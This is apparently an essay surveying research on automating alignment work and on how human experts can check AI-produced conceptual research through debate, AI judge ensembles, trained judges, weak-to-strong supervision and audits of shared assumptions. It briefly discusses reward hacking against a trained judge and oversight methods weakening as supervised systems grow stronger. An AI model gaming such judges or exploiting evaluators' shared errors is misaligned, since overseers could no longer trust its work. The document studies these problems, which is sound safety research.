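Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), thinks the problem is most serious in conceptual alignment research, which people have to judge mainly by thinking and arguing. This work includes identifying new threats and clarifying what it means to be an agent. Empirical alignment research, such as testing whether a training method reduces cheating, resembles ordinary science, where experiments can show that an idea is wrong. Safety cases are partly conceptual because someone has to combine varied evidence into one estimate of risk.

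Carlsmith argues that automating empirical research would help people evaluate research that isn't empirical, because agents could run huge numbers of experiments on evaluation methods. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people notice them. They could also have two models argue for opposite answers to a question with a known answer, and see whether a person who doesn't know the answer can pick the right one.

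An experiment of the second kind gives his proposal some support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged questions requiring expert knowledge about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Their accuracy rose from 41% before the debates to 58% afterwards. On related topics it rose from 51% to 58%, which could easily be chance. Debate is promising, but people were still wrong about four times in ten. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which debate and three other forms of oversight became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

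These experiments need questions with known answers, so their lessons may not apply to a safety case. Measuring how well models judge conceptual arguments could reduce this uncertainty. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) combines three tests, the largest of which compares models' ratings of 1,461 arguments with experts' ratings. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91, because the experts' ratings contain some noise. But one researcher rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score partly means agreeing with her.

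Jan Leike is optimistic in *Alignment is not solved* because he thinks people only need to build an automated researcher that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research, rather than align a superintelligence directly. He expects them to understand its work because it is in their own field. He suggests replicating the most interesting results, which removes chance errors but may leave shared ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate their shared errors. Judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, so a different model is a somewhat better check than a copy.

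Leike's proposal to filter the findings has a similar limit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging a committee's scores reduces individual members' errors but can't remove errors they all share. But both papers concern judges that give opinions. A replication that collects new data by a different method can expose an error that another opinion would miss.

His other suggestion, training on a small amount of targeted expert data, has more direct support. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, training on a few hundred expert-rated critiques closed about half the gap between a 27-billion-parameter model and Claude Opus 4.8. In the most closely examined part of the test data, the trained judge no longer gave any worthless critique a very high score. This approach uses expert time efficiently, because a judge trained on one set of ratings can then assess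 thousands of arguments. But the judge will also learn any consistent mistakes in the ratings, and nobody has yet trained a model to score well with it. The researchers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge when they try.

Wen and colleagues suggest that weak-to-strong supervision could help with research that has no clear score. If a strong model can learn reliably from an unreliable teacher, people whose own judgments are sometimes wrong could still train agents to judge such work. Anthropic's account of the study gives the example of judging how well Claude plans research projects. The methods found so far are not yet a general solution. Even the best one recovered only 47% of the performance gap in coding, compared with 94% in mathematics.

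This plan is also circular. The agents found their methods by checking predictions against known answers, which a fuzzy task doesn't have. People would have to trust that a method proven on gradable tasks still works when the teacher's errors are human and consistent. Bowkis and colleagues make the same objection to any training on easier substitutes, since measuring how well the training carries over requires being able to evaluate the real task.

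Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them, which is encouraging for brief review. They expect this to change if training rewards only results, and suggest also training agents to produce work that people can follow.

### Checking parts, single claims or the whole argument

Breaking a fuzzy question into smaller ones saves expert time if people judge the parts better than the whole. Cooper and colleagues provide some evidence that they do. Experts who rated single arguments with a detailed rubric agreed with one another much more than they agreed with models, whereas the safety researchers who rated whole proposals alone agreed barely more often than chance. But the two studies measured agreement differently, and experts can agree and still be wrong. The rubric also didn't make the work quick. Four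 to six people rated each of about 50 arguments in a validation set, then spent seven to eight hours discussing them, or about nine minutes per argument.

Some parts of a question will remain fuzzy however finely someone divides it. For example, an expert might still have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about the next agent. The parts also have to be recombined. Bowkis and colleagues note that methods such as debate combine parts like the steps of a deductive argument, while a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another. Even work that looks crisp is full of small judgement calls, so a list of separate "fuzzy parts" would leave many of them out, as a comment on *Alignment is not solved* points out.

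A deep audit of a few claims can be valuable if the expert chooses claims that much of the argument depends on, and random audits are a poor way to find them. Correcting the miscounted survey response left METR's main objection in place. The theory that severe harm requires stealth mattered far more to DeepMind's case, because without it the stealth tests are much weaker evidence of safety.

Reviewing how the findings fit together is probably the best use of the first hour. In the ten-paper example, an expert who notices the shared assumption raises the estimated chance that all the evidence is worthless from one in 10 million to one in five, without auditing any of the papers. An agent could list what each paper assumes, and the expert could look for assumptions that recur or that the list omits.

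The expert can then ask for a test that doesn't rely on the shared assumption. If the new test has an independent 20% chance of being worthless, the chance that all eleven pieces of evidence are worthless falls to 4%. Ten clean audits by someone who might share the assumption would leave it at 11%. This works only if such a test exists and someone recognises the assumption, so consulting people with different backgrounds helps. Barrett and colleagues had each reviewer list concerns independently before any discussion, to avoid groupthink, and set out to show that the system was unsafe. When they tried to weigh the evidence formally, they learned from the exercise but couldn't use the results directly, partly because the evidence overlapped. A plain list of shared assumptions may therefore be more useful than a precise-looking probability.

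For very large collections of research, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent produce a few new studies that capture what the whole collection showed. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and its accuracy would show how much information the new studies preserved. Experts would have less to read and fewer connections to consider. But if the original papers share a mistake, the new studies could reproduce it, and the predictions could still match the original conclusions.

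Nobody seems to have compared these uses of expert time on the same body of agents' work. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could do so. The experiments would use problems that specialists can judge but non-specialists can't, so that specialists can provide the answer key. Researchers could hide isolated errors and one false shared assumption in a set of papers, then give groups of non-specialists equal time, with one group checking parts, another auditing a few claims and a third reviewing the whole argument. Including some sound sets would show how often each approach raises a false alarm.
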